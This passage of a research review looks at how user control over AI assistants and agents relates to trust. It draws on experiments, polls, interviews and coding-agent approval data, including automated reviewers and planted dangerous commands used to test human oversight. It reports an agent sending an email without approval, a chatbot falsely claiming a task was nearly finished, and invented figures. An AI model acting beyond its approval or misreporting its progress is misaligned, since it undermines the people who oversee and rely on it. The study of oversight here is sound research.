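The joint result is fragile, though. The abstract gives 451 participants but the analysis gives 462, and the p-value is so close to 0.05 that adding or removing 11 people could move it across the threshold. The researchers also ran the two versions in separate phases, so anything that changed in between, such as server speed, could look like an effect of the approval step. Age made a clearer difference than the approval step. Younger people found the chatbot more transparent and useful.

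### Editing the plan and supervising the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant that gave people much more to do than press "approve". The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early large language model. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment, such as a bank transfer or a flight booking.

The 248 participants were in four groups, which took part in planning, execution, both or neither. Those who took part in planning could add, delete, rewrite and split steps. Those who took part in execution could approve each action, send it back with a comment, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. Everyone did six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. They earned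 an extra five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

Most people used the controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once, and 114 of the 124 who supervised the execution changed at least one action. Yet neither kind of control had a significant effect on trust. The questionnaire scored the assistant's competence separately from its developers' intentions, which are close to benevolence, so opposite changes in the two can't have cancelled out in a single average. Nor can the result be due to people overlooking the controls, though that remains possible for the approval step in the business-trip experiment. He and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. They didn't measure perceived control, so it is unknown whether using the controls made people feel more in charge.

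People who took part in the planning were less confident in the plans than people whose assistant did everything, and those who took part in the execution were less confident in the execution. Taking part also made the session more demanding, and editing plans made it more frustrating. People can apparently become less sure that a booking is right without thinking worse of the assistant that made it, perhaps because they doubt their own changes.

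The plans for the alarm, the flight and the week in Japan were correct from the start, and letting people edit them lowered their average quality. For the alarm, 95% of results were correct when the assistant worked alone, but only 75% when people edited the plan and then let the assistant carry it out.

Control helped in other tasks. The plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, although the software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while 10% and 13% did in the two groups that could edit it. In the Japan task, the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. Supervising the execution raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people with a fixed plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and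 56% right, with no clear difference between them.

After each plan, participants also said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. When people had to accept a flawed plan unchanged, between 79% and 97% of them trusted it, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people better at judging them, and in the alarm task it made them worse. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, so people had little reason to suspect them. A traveller could similarly read an orderly plan for Lisbon without noticing that it had no step for booking the flight home. One participant found the planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

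### Asking only when there is a risk

Both experiments varied how much control users had. A third approach, risk-contingent autonomy, changes when they have it. The system acts alone by default and asks the user only when it detects a risk. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with 450 people in the United States.

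Participants first gave the researchers real information about themselves, including three things they wouldn't want their colleagues or relatives to know, such as a debt or an appointment with a therapist. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion about a family holiday. Software played the two other people in the chat. The agent wrote five messages, and a separate language model checked each one for secrets.

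Some participants had to approve every message before the agent sent it, while others watched it send everything itself. The risk-contingent agent sent messages itself but held one for approval when the detector found a possible secret. The warning was the same in every version, so the versions differed only in participants' power to stop a message.

The researchers also varied the agent's access to the participant's information. The agent had all of it, everything except the secrets, or none. Combining the three levels of autonomy with the three levels of access made nine groups of 50 people.

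People trusted the risk-contingent agent 0.49 points more, on a seven-point scale, than the agent that always asked. They trusted the agent that never asked about as much as the one that always asked. The 0.49 figure applies only to agents with full access to the participant's information, because the statistical model lets the effect of autonomy depend on access, and its main coefficient describes the baseline group, which had full access. The figures for the other groups come from adding the model's interaction terms. The table gives trust in points above or below an agent that had full access and always asked.

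| When the agent asks | Full access | Everything except the secrets | No personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| At a detected risk | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.87 |
| Never | −0.09 | +0.86 | +0.65 |

When the agent didn't have the secrets, asking only when there was a risk did worse than always asking, by 0.23 and 0.10 points, but both differences could be due to chance. Averaged over the three levels of access, the agent that asked only when there was a risk had a negligible advantage of about 0.05 points.

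This fits what the participants saw. An agent that has no secret information can't reveal any, and when the researchers checked all 2,250 messages by hand, they found no false alarms for the risk-contingent agent in these groups. It should therefore never have stopped to ask, although Zhang and colleagues also state that everyone who used it received at least one request. In practice, it behaved just like the agent that never asked. The two still differ by about 0.2 points in the table, in opposite directions in the middle and right columns. Differences this small are probably noise, or a result of what people had read about their agent beforehand.

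The 0.49-point gain in trust was thus for an agent that leaked secrets, since every participant whose agent had full access had at least one secret in its messages. Keeping the secrets from the agent raised trust more, by 0.88 points when the agent always asked. Restricting access was also a form of user control, because participants had marked the secrets themselves and the software enforced the limit. With the limit in place, trust was nearly the same whether the agent always asked or never asked. But an agent that can't reach the secrets also behaves better, so the higher trust may reflect its behaviour as much as any feeling of control.

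### How much of the gain came from feeling in control

Zhang and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis. With full access, the risk-contingent agent raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, compared with the agent that always asked. Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.42 more points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that passes through perceived control:

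0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 0.20

On this account, roughly two-fifths of the 0.49 points came from people feeling more in control. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.01 to 0.39 points.

Of the results on conversational systems so far, this comes closest to supporting the designers' view that objective control increases perceived control, which in turn increases trust. But the people who felt more in control could stop fewer messages, which is the opposite of what the designers' view predicts. The evidence that perceived control increases trust has the usual weakness that the researchers measured perceived control and didn't assign it. Someone who was shocked to see their debt in a message to their aunt, for example, would probably rate both control and trust low.

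The questions about control were also narrow. All of them were about personal information, such as who could get it and what the agent revealed. In Modre's washing-machine experiment, which asked about control over the search, each extra point of perceived control was associated with only 0.06 more points of trust. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different scales and statistical models. Still, perceived control may matter more for trust when people have information they want to keep private than when they are choosing an appliance.

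Another figure in the same analysis looks wrong. The risk-contingent agent raised the share of people who noticed sensitive information by 0.06, and this supposedly added 0.36 points of trust. Noticing the information would then have to raise a person's trust by six points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers excluded people affected by detector errors, the estimate fell to −0.03. The effect through perceived control was much more robust, at 0.24.

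Zhang and colleagues conclude that more control doesn't necessarily make people feel more in control. The results from the groups whose agent had full access fit that conclusion. Across all nine groups, though, people most often felt in control (86%) when they approved every message from an agent that didn't know their secrets, and least often (42%) when they watched an agent with full access act alone. Being able to stop messages still seems to matter, as does having an agent that gives people no reason to worry.

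### Did people catch more leaks?

Trust in the risk-contingent agent would be more appropriate if the agent also protected secrets better. Zhang and colleagues report that this agent helped people notice leaks. Among people whose agent had full access, 68% noticed sensitive information when the agent asked them upon detecting a risk, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked.

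With 50 people in each group, these percentages represent 34, 31 and 29 people, so the advantage over always asking is three people. The researchers don't report a direct test of the three percentages, but their mediation model compares asking at a risk with always asking. The estimated advantage of asking at a risk is 6 percentage points, with a range from 13 points worse to 24 points better, so chance could easily explain the difference.

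Slightly more people acted to protect themselves after noticing a leak with the agent that always asked than with the risk-contingent agent. Of the 31 people who noticed a leak with the agent that always asked, 30 removed at least one secret from a message, compared with 28 of the 34 who noticed one with the risk-contingent agent.

The detector also missed 61 of the 377 messages that revealed a secret. When the agent always asked, the user still had a chance to catch these, but the risk-contingent agent sent them without asking. This happened to 21 of its 50 users with full access. The researchers had also replaced 11 participants for whom the detector had missed every leak, so the experiment leaves out the cases in which this design would have done worst.

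A better detector would help, but it would also change how often the agent asks. In later tests on the same messages, GPT-5.5 missed 7 leaks but raised 106 false alarms, while the original detector raised 3. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 leaks and raised 27 false alarms. A company building a risk-contingent travel assistant would similarly have to choose between stopping for every unusual fare, including many that are fine, and letting some bad ones through.

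### Regret over actions that nobody approved

In *Assistant or Actor?*, twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. They completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and the agent never asked for approval. After each task, they rated on five-point scales how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

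| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline among mixed files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because all 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One wrote that sending it unchecked seemed risky, but that the agent had done a good job. Another had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. On this view, a general instruction does not include permission for the final step, so the travel assistant would still need permission to pay for a particular flight after being told to "book me a trip to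 Lisbon."

The researchers call this pattern delegation regret. People accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their approval. The pattern also appeared on a smaller scale in the scheduling task, where the agent produced a useful schedule but surprised eight students by saving a file in their folder. One student objected mainly that the agent had not mentioned the file, a problem that better disclosure could solve without another approval step.

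These comments are good evidence that people want to approve some actions, but the evidence that acting without approval lowered trust is much weaker. Students thought the email was the least successful of the five tasks, so they may have trusted the agent less because it wrote a mediocre email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, after a harmless search for a date. No student used a version that asked for approval first. Such a version might have earned more trust, or students might have used the extra step to find faults in the draft.

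"Regret" may also be too strong a word, since it is the researchers' label for a pattern in written comments and ratings. No student ruled out using the agent again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

### Who starts the delegation

The students began every task themselves, so their complaints were about a later step. An assistant can also start a task uninvited. For example, it might find a meeting in Lisbon in the traveller's calendar and offer to book a flight. The traveller has the final say because they can refuse, but they didn't choose to hand over the task.

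In *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation*, Adam, Diebel and colleagues (2024) compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the technology. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, they found that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves. When the system starts it, people may show reactance (resistance to a perceived threat to their freedom).

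In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) argue that unsolicited help can threaten people's view of themselves, perhaps because it implies that they couldn't manage alone. This would make people less willing to accept the help, less likely to use the assistant later and less optimistic about how well it will perform. Their two experiments, with 761 and 571 people, used written scenarios about assistants at work. People may feel more or less threatened by a real offer of help that saves them time than by an imagined one.

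*Delegation of Purchasing Tasks to AI* (Ahmad Husairi, 2024) reports three experiments in which people were less likely to adopt AI for shopping when delegating the task made them feel less able to choose and decide for themselves. This supports the idea that perceived control affects people's willingness to use a system. None of this work shows that trust is the reason, since a person can believe that an assistant would choose a good coat and still want to choose it themselves.

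The risk-contingent agent decides when the user gets a say, yet people with full access felt more in control with it than people who always had a say. This doesn't fully fit the idea that people dislike it when a system takes the initiative. People may accept a system that hands decisions back to them even if they object to one that takes decisions away uninvited, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

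### Stakes, reversibility and the number of requests

The four studies seem to disagree. Asking for approval made no clear difference to trust in two of them, and asking only in some cases raised trust in a third. In the fourth, every student complained that the assistant never asked. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Study | What was at stake | Could the user take the action back? | Requests for approval | Trust |
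|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennekeuser and colleagues | A request for an imaginary trip | Not tested | One or none | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | Simulated payments and bookings | Partly, by repeating a step | One per action, or none | No clear difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real secrets, with simulated listeners | No | Five, about two, or none | Higher with about two than with five, if the agent knew the secrets |
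| *Assistant or Actor?* | Student tasks with invented documents | Not the email | None | Lowest for the email |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent approval requests tire people and make them feel less autonomous, but their own results count against this explanation. Always asking should have looked especially bad when the agent had no secrets to reveal, because the comparison was then between five requests and none. Instead, trust was as high with five requests as with none, or slightly higher. When the agent did know the secrets, selective asking spared people only about three approvals in a 15-minute study. Fatigue may well matter over months of daily use, but it probably doesn't explain the results of this experiment.

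The timing of the requests may be a better explanation. If an agent stops only when something is wrong, users can take each stop as a warning and relax the rest of the time. People whose agent always asked saw the same warnings, but had to treat every message as a possible problem. This would explain why people felt more in control with the risk-contingent agent even though it gave them less control. It would also mean that some of their trust was misplaced, since for 21 of the 50 people the agent had not stopped for a real leak. Researchers could test this by comparing an agent that asks at two risky messages with one that asks at two messages chosen at random.

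The effect of stakes is harder to judge because none of the studies varied stakes alone. He et al. chose three tasks that people in a small pilot study thought risky and three that they thought safe. All the risky tasks came with flawed plans and all the safe ones with correct plans, so any difference between the two sets could be due to the risk or to the quality of the plans. The students' highest-stakes task was checking an assignment, and they trusted the agent about as much there as when it looked up a date. But the agent only named the right file and left the submission to the student. This shows that high stakes alone don't make people demand approval, but not that stakes are irrelevant once an agent acts.

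Low stakes could still explain why the approval step did so little in the business-trip experiment, because if control works by reducing what people stand to lose, it can't do much when nothing is at risk. Control should then also change reliance more than trust, but none of the four studies let people decide whether to hand the assistant another real task. Zhang and colleagues asked how willing people would be to use their agent again. With full access, willingness was 0.67 points higher for the risk-contingent agent than for the one that always asked, but this difference was not statistically significant.

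Reversibility fits the students' comments best. They could ignore a bad recommendation or schedule, but they couldn't unsend an email. The email was also the only action that reached another person, so the study can't separate the effects of the two properties, as the researchers acknowledge. An "undo send" button that works for a minute would help separate them, because the email would still be addressed to someone else but the student could take it back.

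However, the agent that revealed secrets without asking scored only 0.09 points lower than the one that always asked, so irreversible actions without approval may not always damage trust. The gap may be small because an approval step has two effects that cancel out. It lets people stop a leak, but it also shows them, message by message, that the agent was about to reveal something private.

Users' expectations may also matter. Zhang and colleagues told participants in advance what their agent could do and what they could control, and checked that they understood. The students received no such explanation, and the interface did not make clear when an action would take effect without a review. A traveller who has switched on automatic booking may therefore accept a non-refundable ticket that would anger someone who thought the assistant was still comparing prices.

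## What users say about control in surveys and interviews

In surveys and interviews, people describe assistants they chose themselves and have often used for months. Their answers are closer to everyday life than experimental results, but harder to interpret because researchers didn't assign them more or less control, as they would in an experiment. The answers also reveal only perceived control, since someone may agree that they can interrupt their assistant at any time without ever having tried.

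### Questionnaires that link control to trust

Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who had recently used AI tools to develop software but weren't professional developers. The survey measured "sense of agency", which here means much the same as perceived control, with three statements about being free to interrupt the agent, being able to change parts of its output, and controlling the direction of the final result. Three other statements measured trust, including "Overall, I trust the outputs generated by the agent".

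Gong and Gong used structural equation modelling, in which researchers decide which variables affect which others and then estimate the strength of all the links at once. In their model, agency affected perceived reliability, which in turn affected trust. The first link was weak (0.091) and the second strong (0.716). Agency's effect on trust through reliability was 0.066, which just missed statistical significance (p = .052). Also through reliability, understanding the agent's reasoning had an effect of 0.431 on trust, and feeling that the agent kept to one's intentions had an effect of 0.341.

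The plain correlation between agency and trust was higher, at 0.232. Agency had almost no correlation with reliability (0.006), so something the model left out must explain most of its connection with trust. Gong and Gong suggest that people who can step in become more confident in themselves rather than in the AI, and expect the work to turn out well because they can fix it. If so, a traveller who can edit every booking might expect a good trip without thinking any better of the assistant.

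Two other questionnaires from 2026 do not provide evidence about trust, though they can easily seem to. Wang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Perceived control and immersion in AI chatbot interaction*, surveyed 338 chatbot users in China, nearly three-quarters of them aged 25 or under. They separated control over the conversation, such as its pace and changes of topic, from control over the content of the answers, such as their focus and relevance. People who reported more of either kind of control also tended to feel that the chatbot was close and immediate, and people who felt this tended to be more immersed, or absorbed, in the conversation. Combining the paths in their model gives a total association with immersion of about 0.31 for control over the conversation and 0.33 for control over content. These results don't show that control goes with trust, because a person can be absorbed in an argument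 with a chatbot they don't believe.

*GAI hallucinations and user dependence* (Liu, Jiang and Pang, 2026) examined how perceived control over generative AI (GAI) relates to dependence on it. Researchers at Nanning University in China asked 546 people, mostly students, whether they used AI to escape their problems, struggled to cut down, felt uncomfortable without it or had suffered at work or college because of it. They measured perceived control with statements such as "I believe these GAI responses are controllable". People who thought the AI's answers were more controllable also reported more of these problems, with each extra point of perceived control associated with 0.19 more points of dependence after the model accounted for trust, frustration and doubts about relying on AI.

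### Which comes first?

A one-time questionnaire can't show whether control leads to trust or the reverse. Users who already trust an assistant may feel more in control because they expect it to follow their instructions, and so interpret an ambiguous reply as compliance. They may also give it more instructions, and see more of them work.

The statistics don't show whether a sense of agency leads to trust or the reverse, because the standardized coefficient is 0.232 whichever one is used to predict the other. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of 153 chatbot users, treated perceived control as the outcome. Trust, the habit of checking answers and the combination of the two explained only 14% of the differences in perceived control. On average, the same people rated their satisfaction at 4.22 and their sense of control at 3.33.

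How accurate people think a system is may also affect their answers about both trust and control. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, everyone read the same dialogue between a user and an AI system. The researchers told half of them that experts had verified the answer, and the other half that it contained fabricated information. On seven-point scales, the second group rated trust 1.08 points lower and controllability 0.96 points lower. The dialogue was a still image, so neither group could control anything, and the remark about accuracy was enough to change both ratings. In an ordinary survey, people whose chatbot has been accurate lately could therefore report more trust and more control, even if neither affects the other.

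Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Gong and Gong estimate that such habits could account for between 24% and 37% of the variation in the answers. They probably don't explain the correlation of 0.232, though, because they should also have raised agency's correlations with the other scales, which were close to zero. It is odd that people's sense of being able to direct an agent was almost uncorrelated (−0.052) with their saying that it follows their instructions. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

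Surveying the same people twice would help show whether feeling in control increases trust. If, among travellers who start with similar trust in their assistant, those who feel more in control in spring trust it more by autumn, then control is at least a plausible cause.

### Polls on handing tasks to agents

Pollsters have asked how much people would let an AI agent do. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reported a Censuswide poll of 2,000 British adults. Of these, 34% would accept no AI control at all, 27% preferred AI to prepare things and wait for their approval, and 23% would let it handle routine tasks but require their permission for important ones. Together, these groups make up the 84% of Britons who, according to the article, "fear handing too much control over to AI agents". But half of the respondents chose one of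 the two middle options, which resemble a confirmation request and risk-contingent autonomy. TechRadar does not name who paid for the poll.

Companies with a commercial interest paid for most of the other polls. EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises businesses on AI, published British results in *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026). Okta and Signicat sell software for checking identities and permissions. Their surveys appear in Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) and IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026). The payments company Adyen paid for the poll behind The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*. Two marketing companies, Zeta and Croud (2026), also ran polls. Zeta's results are in The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*.

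| Who paid | Who answered | What they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | 2,000 US adults who shop with AI | AI buying gifts within a budget, without a review of each one | 9% |
| EY | 1,000 UK consumers | Relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems | 14% |
| Signicat | European consumers | AI making a small purchase | 19% |
| Okta | North American consumers | AI making final decisions and acting, or handling routine and less important tasks | 37% |
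| Adyen | 2,000 UK adults | AI shopping for them, including payment | Almost half |
| Croud | More than 2,000 UK consumers | AI buying for them in at least one category | 56% |

The British figures alone range from 14% (EY) to 56% (Croud), and much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Someone who would let AI reorder washing powder, but nothing else, would count towards Croud's figure but not EY's. EY also asked whether people would be "comfortable relying on" autonomous systems, which measures reliance as much as trust.

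The sponsor matters too, since it chooses the questions and the headline. A payments company benefits if shops prepare for agents that pay, while companies that sell permission software benefit if shops worry about agents acting without permission. The same pollster ran Adyen's poll and the one in TechRadar, with samples of the same size. Adyen's headline was that almost half of Britons are ready to let AI shop and pay, while the other poll's was that 84% are afraid of giving it too much control.

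### What approval changes

The polls agree more closely that people are more willing to let AI act for them when they keep some control. Given three options for buying holiday gifts, 9% of Zeta's respondents would let AI buy without reviewing each purchase, 50% would let it buy if they approved each purchase first, and 40% preferred to complete the purchases themselves. If everyone in the first group would also accept an approval step, adding one raises the share willing to use such an assistant from 9% to 59%. In Okta's survey, willingness passed 50% for most tasks when people could approve or undo the action. When Signicat asked what would make people more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose final approval and 32% chose being able to override the AI at any point.

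These answers are about willingness to use an assistant and don't show that approval raises trust. Among Zeta's respondents, 92% were already confident in AI's recommendations, so doubts about its skill are unlikely to be the main reason nine in ten wanted to approve or make each purchase. Doubts about motives may matter more, because 58% would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it. Despite their confidence, 94% checked AI's output against other sources at least sometimes.

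People may also use an agent before they feel comfortable with it. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, EY (2026) found that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used an agent to buy something. Two-thirds of the whole sample called human oversight essential. A poll of 2,026 US adults for SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, found that 68% used an agent every week for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with one using their card details (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*). Respondents may have understood "agent" differently, though, and some of that 68% may have been thinking of an ordinary chatbot.

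### Reasons for keeping control

Academic surveys are less exposed to commercial interests, but the large ones have asked different questions. King's College London published a survey of 2,055 UK adults, which the pollster Deltapoll conducted in June 2026. In it, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of worries about privacy and security, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. These answers are about the choice of whether to deal with AI at all, a kind of control that a confirmation request doesn't offer.

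*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers delegation in more detail, but its sample was only 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person rated one from each area. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more of the work, which conflicts with the expectation that trust and user control rise together. A person who values control may simply not trust the agent yet.

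The same survey found that people wanted less automation when they thought it would make a task less fulfilling, a reason for keeping control that has little to do with trust. Someone who enjoys choosing a honeymoon hotel won't hand over the choice just because the assistant has become more reliable. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final authority. The paper therefore distinguishes between doing the work, working together, leading and having authority. Polls on how much control people would give to AI don't separate these.

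Inexperience with technology doesn't seem to explain the wish for control. *Assistant or Actor?* surveyed 64 students before its sessions with OpenClaw. Most studied computer science, and 70% used AI tools every day. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully, while 42% were happy to share control and 33% wanted to do most of the work by hand with occasional help. However, a quarter had never used an agent, so their preferences may change with practice.

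### Steering a conversation about one's own life

*Generative Confidants* followed 24 frequent users of AI for emotional support, most of them young and living in the UK. They kept diaries of their conversations for two weeks and then took part in interviews. Seventeen described learning to shape how the AI responded by adding background, rewriting their instructions or telling it what to remember. The study treats this learning as part of how their trust developed. One person said that giving specific instructions made them trust the AI a bit more.

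Another participant, under the pseudonym Xiam, wrote in one diary entry of feeling "unseen" by the AI's replies and disliking the prompt they had set up. By the next entry, Xiam had changed the prompt and felt relieved and better understood. A questionnaire that people answer only once can't show how their feelings change after they use a control and get different replies. However, this example covers only one person and two conversations, and the second may have been about an easier subject.

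The study lists people's awareness of their own control as one of the things that drive trust. But their answers also fit the theory that control replaces trust. Most of the 21 people who saw themselves as in control said they didn't fully trust the replies and judged for themselves what to believe. If so, they could talk to an unreliable system about their private lives because they made the final judgment themselves.

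Steering is also risky in this setting, because people can steer a chatbot towards telling them what they want to hear. Twelve participants worried about flattery, addiction or isolation, and some thought it was up to the user to ask the AI to disagree. People may well forget to do this once the conversations become a habit. One participant said after six months they picked up the phone and started talking without much thought.

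As described earlier, many interviewees held users mainly responsible for bad outcomes. Americans gave almost the opposite answer in the SEON poll. When asked who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction, 65% of those with an opinion named the company behind the agent, and 14% named themselves. The answers may differ because someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a relationship makes the decision, whereas an agent that pays a fraudster acts in the user's place. But the interviewees were also enthusiasts talking about users in general, and more than half of the Americans gave no opinion. Asking the same people both questions would show how much the agent's role matters.

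### Do users decide whether to trust at all?

A more basic objection to the designers' claim is that trust may not explain why people use AI. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who were recruited as daily chatbot users in 2025. They collected video diaries, interviewed participants for two hours at home or at work, and spoke to 12 of them again later. Google, which has its own chatbot, helped fund the study through its Jigsaw unit, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

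Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean a person's ability to shape the world around them, which is broader than control over a chatbot. For example, a parent in Singapore used AI to learn about autism and judge the expertise of their son's clinicians. The parent said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," referring to the situation rather than the software.

Participants who felt such gains kept using chatbots after serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. The chatbot repeatedly replied that the presentation was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

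In the researchers' account, people weigh what AI adds to their own abilities against the damage an error could do. They conclude that two old assumptions no longer fit, namely that people need a system to be reliable before they will keep using it, and that trust rises with good performance and falls with failures. If the researchers are right, a control could lead people to use an assistant more by making them feel capable, without affecting their trust in it. This resembles Gong and Gong's suggestion that control raises people's confidence in themselves. It would also help to explain why so many Americans use agents they wouldn't give their card details to.

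However, older theories of trust already allow for this kind of weighing. A salesman in the study said a small chance of error was worth the risk if the impact would be low. Under Mayer and colleagues' rule, people act when their trust exceeds the risk they see. The salesman's belief that errors are rare is a judgment of competence, and the low impact makes the risk small. Lee and See also held that trust guides reliance without determining it. The new element is the size of the gain, which the trust questionnaires described earlier don't measure.

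People may also trust a chatbot more than they admit. When a medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice, it gave him an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, saying he had no trust to lose. But he would presumably have checked the figure sooner if he hadn't trusted the chatbot at all.

Errors may still have affected people who kept using AI. The salesman, for example, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a task. The business owner still used her chatbot, but a better test of her trust would be whether she left the next presentation to it the night before a meeting. Theories of trust make predictions about that kind of reliance, while the study mainly describes whether people kept using AI in general.

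Participants had to be daily users, which also limits the argument because it excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error. One man in Singapore often used AI to look things up but reported no greater sense of agency, so that sense can't be necessary for regular use.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and that agents weren't yet widespread when they collected the data. Reliability may matter more with agents, because their mistakes can do more harm. In Signicat's survey, 19% of respondents would trust AI with a small purchase, but only 8% would trust it with an expensive one.

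The argument still gives researchers a good reason to measure what people expect to gain. After a trip, they could ask travellers how capable the assistant makes them feel, how likely it is to be right and how serious a mistake would be, then see which answers predict who lets the assistant make the next booking. But more control doesn't always make people feel more capable. One participant in New York could accept, change or discard every email that ChatGPT drafted for her. She got stuck revising the drafts, blamed herself for the wasted time and ended up believing that the chatbot wrote far better than she did.

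## How people use the control they are given

Polls can show that people want to approve an assistant's actions, but not whether they read each request before approving it. The best records of whether people read requests come from coding agents, which write and run software for developers who instruct them in ordinary language. Developers know far more about computers than most travellers, so if they approve requests without reading them, travellers may well do the same.

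### Approvals, shortcuts and interruptions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Many people also set up the agent to act without asking for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*,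 found the same rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff, who use the company's agent, Codex.

People hand over more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

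Anthropic interprets the first trend as a gradual build-up of trust, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to let it work alone from the start. Following the same people over time would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

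Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, also found that more of the 203 developers they surveyed stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

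People may switch to automatic approval without trusting the system more, or even without deciding to switch. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's user forum, a reply to a complaint confirms that clicking "Run" could switch people to automatic review because of a pre-ticked box in the approval request. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so later usage figures will reflect the company's choice as well as the users'.

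### What a high approval rate means

People may approve 97% of requests because nearly all of them are fine, or because they have stopped reading. The approval rate doesn't show which. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who catches them all approves 99% of requests, and someone who never reads approves 100%.

OpenAI's figures show that a reviewer that doesn't get tired can also have a very high approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The agent took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little harm, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. This reviewer missed about 10% of the cases in one test of overeager behaviour, but an approval rate of 97% is roughly what one would expect if most requests are routine.

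Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. However, people often reject a plan just because they want something different, and those who care about a plan may still miss its flaws, as participants did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

A better test of whether people use their control is to plant an error and see who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

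These results strongly suggest that many people weren't reading the requests. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify its new default. The decline within sessions may also be partly a selection effect. Unless the dangerous command was timed at random, the people who had already seen 50 requests when it appeared may have been those who clicked fastest.

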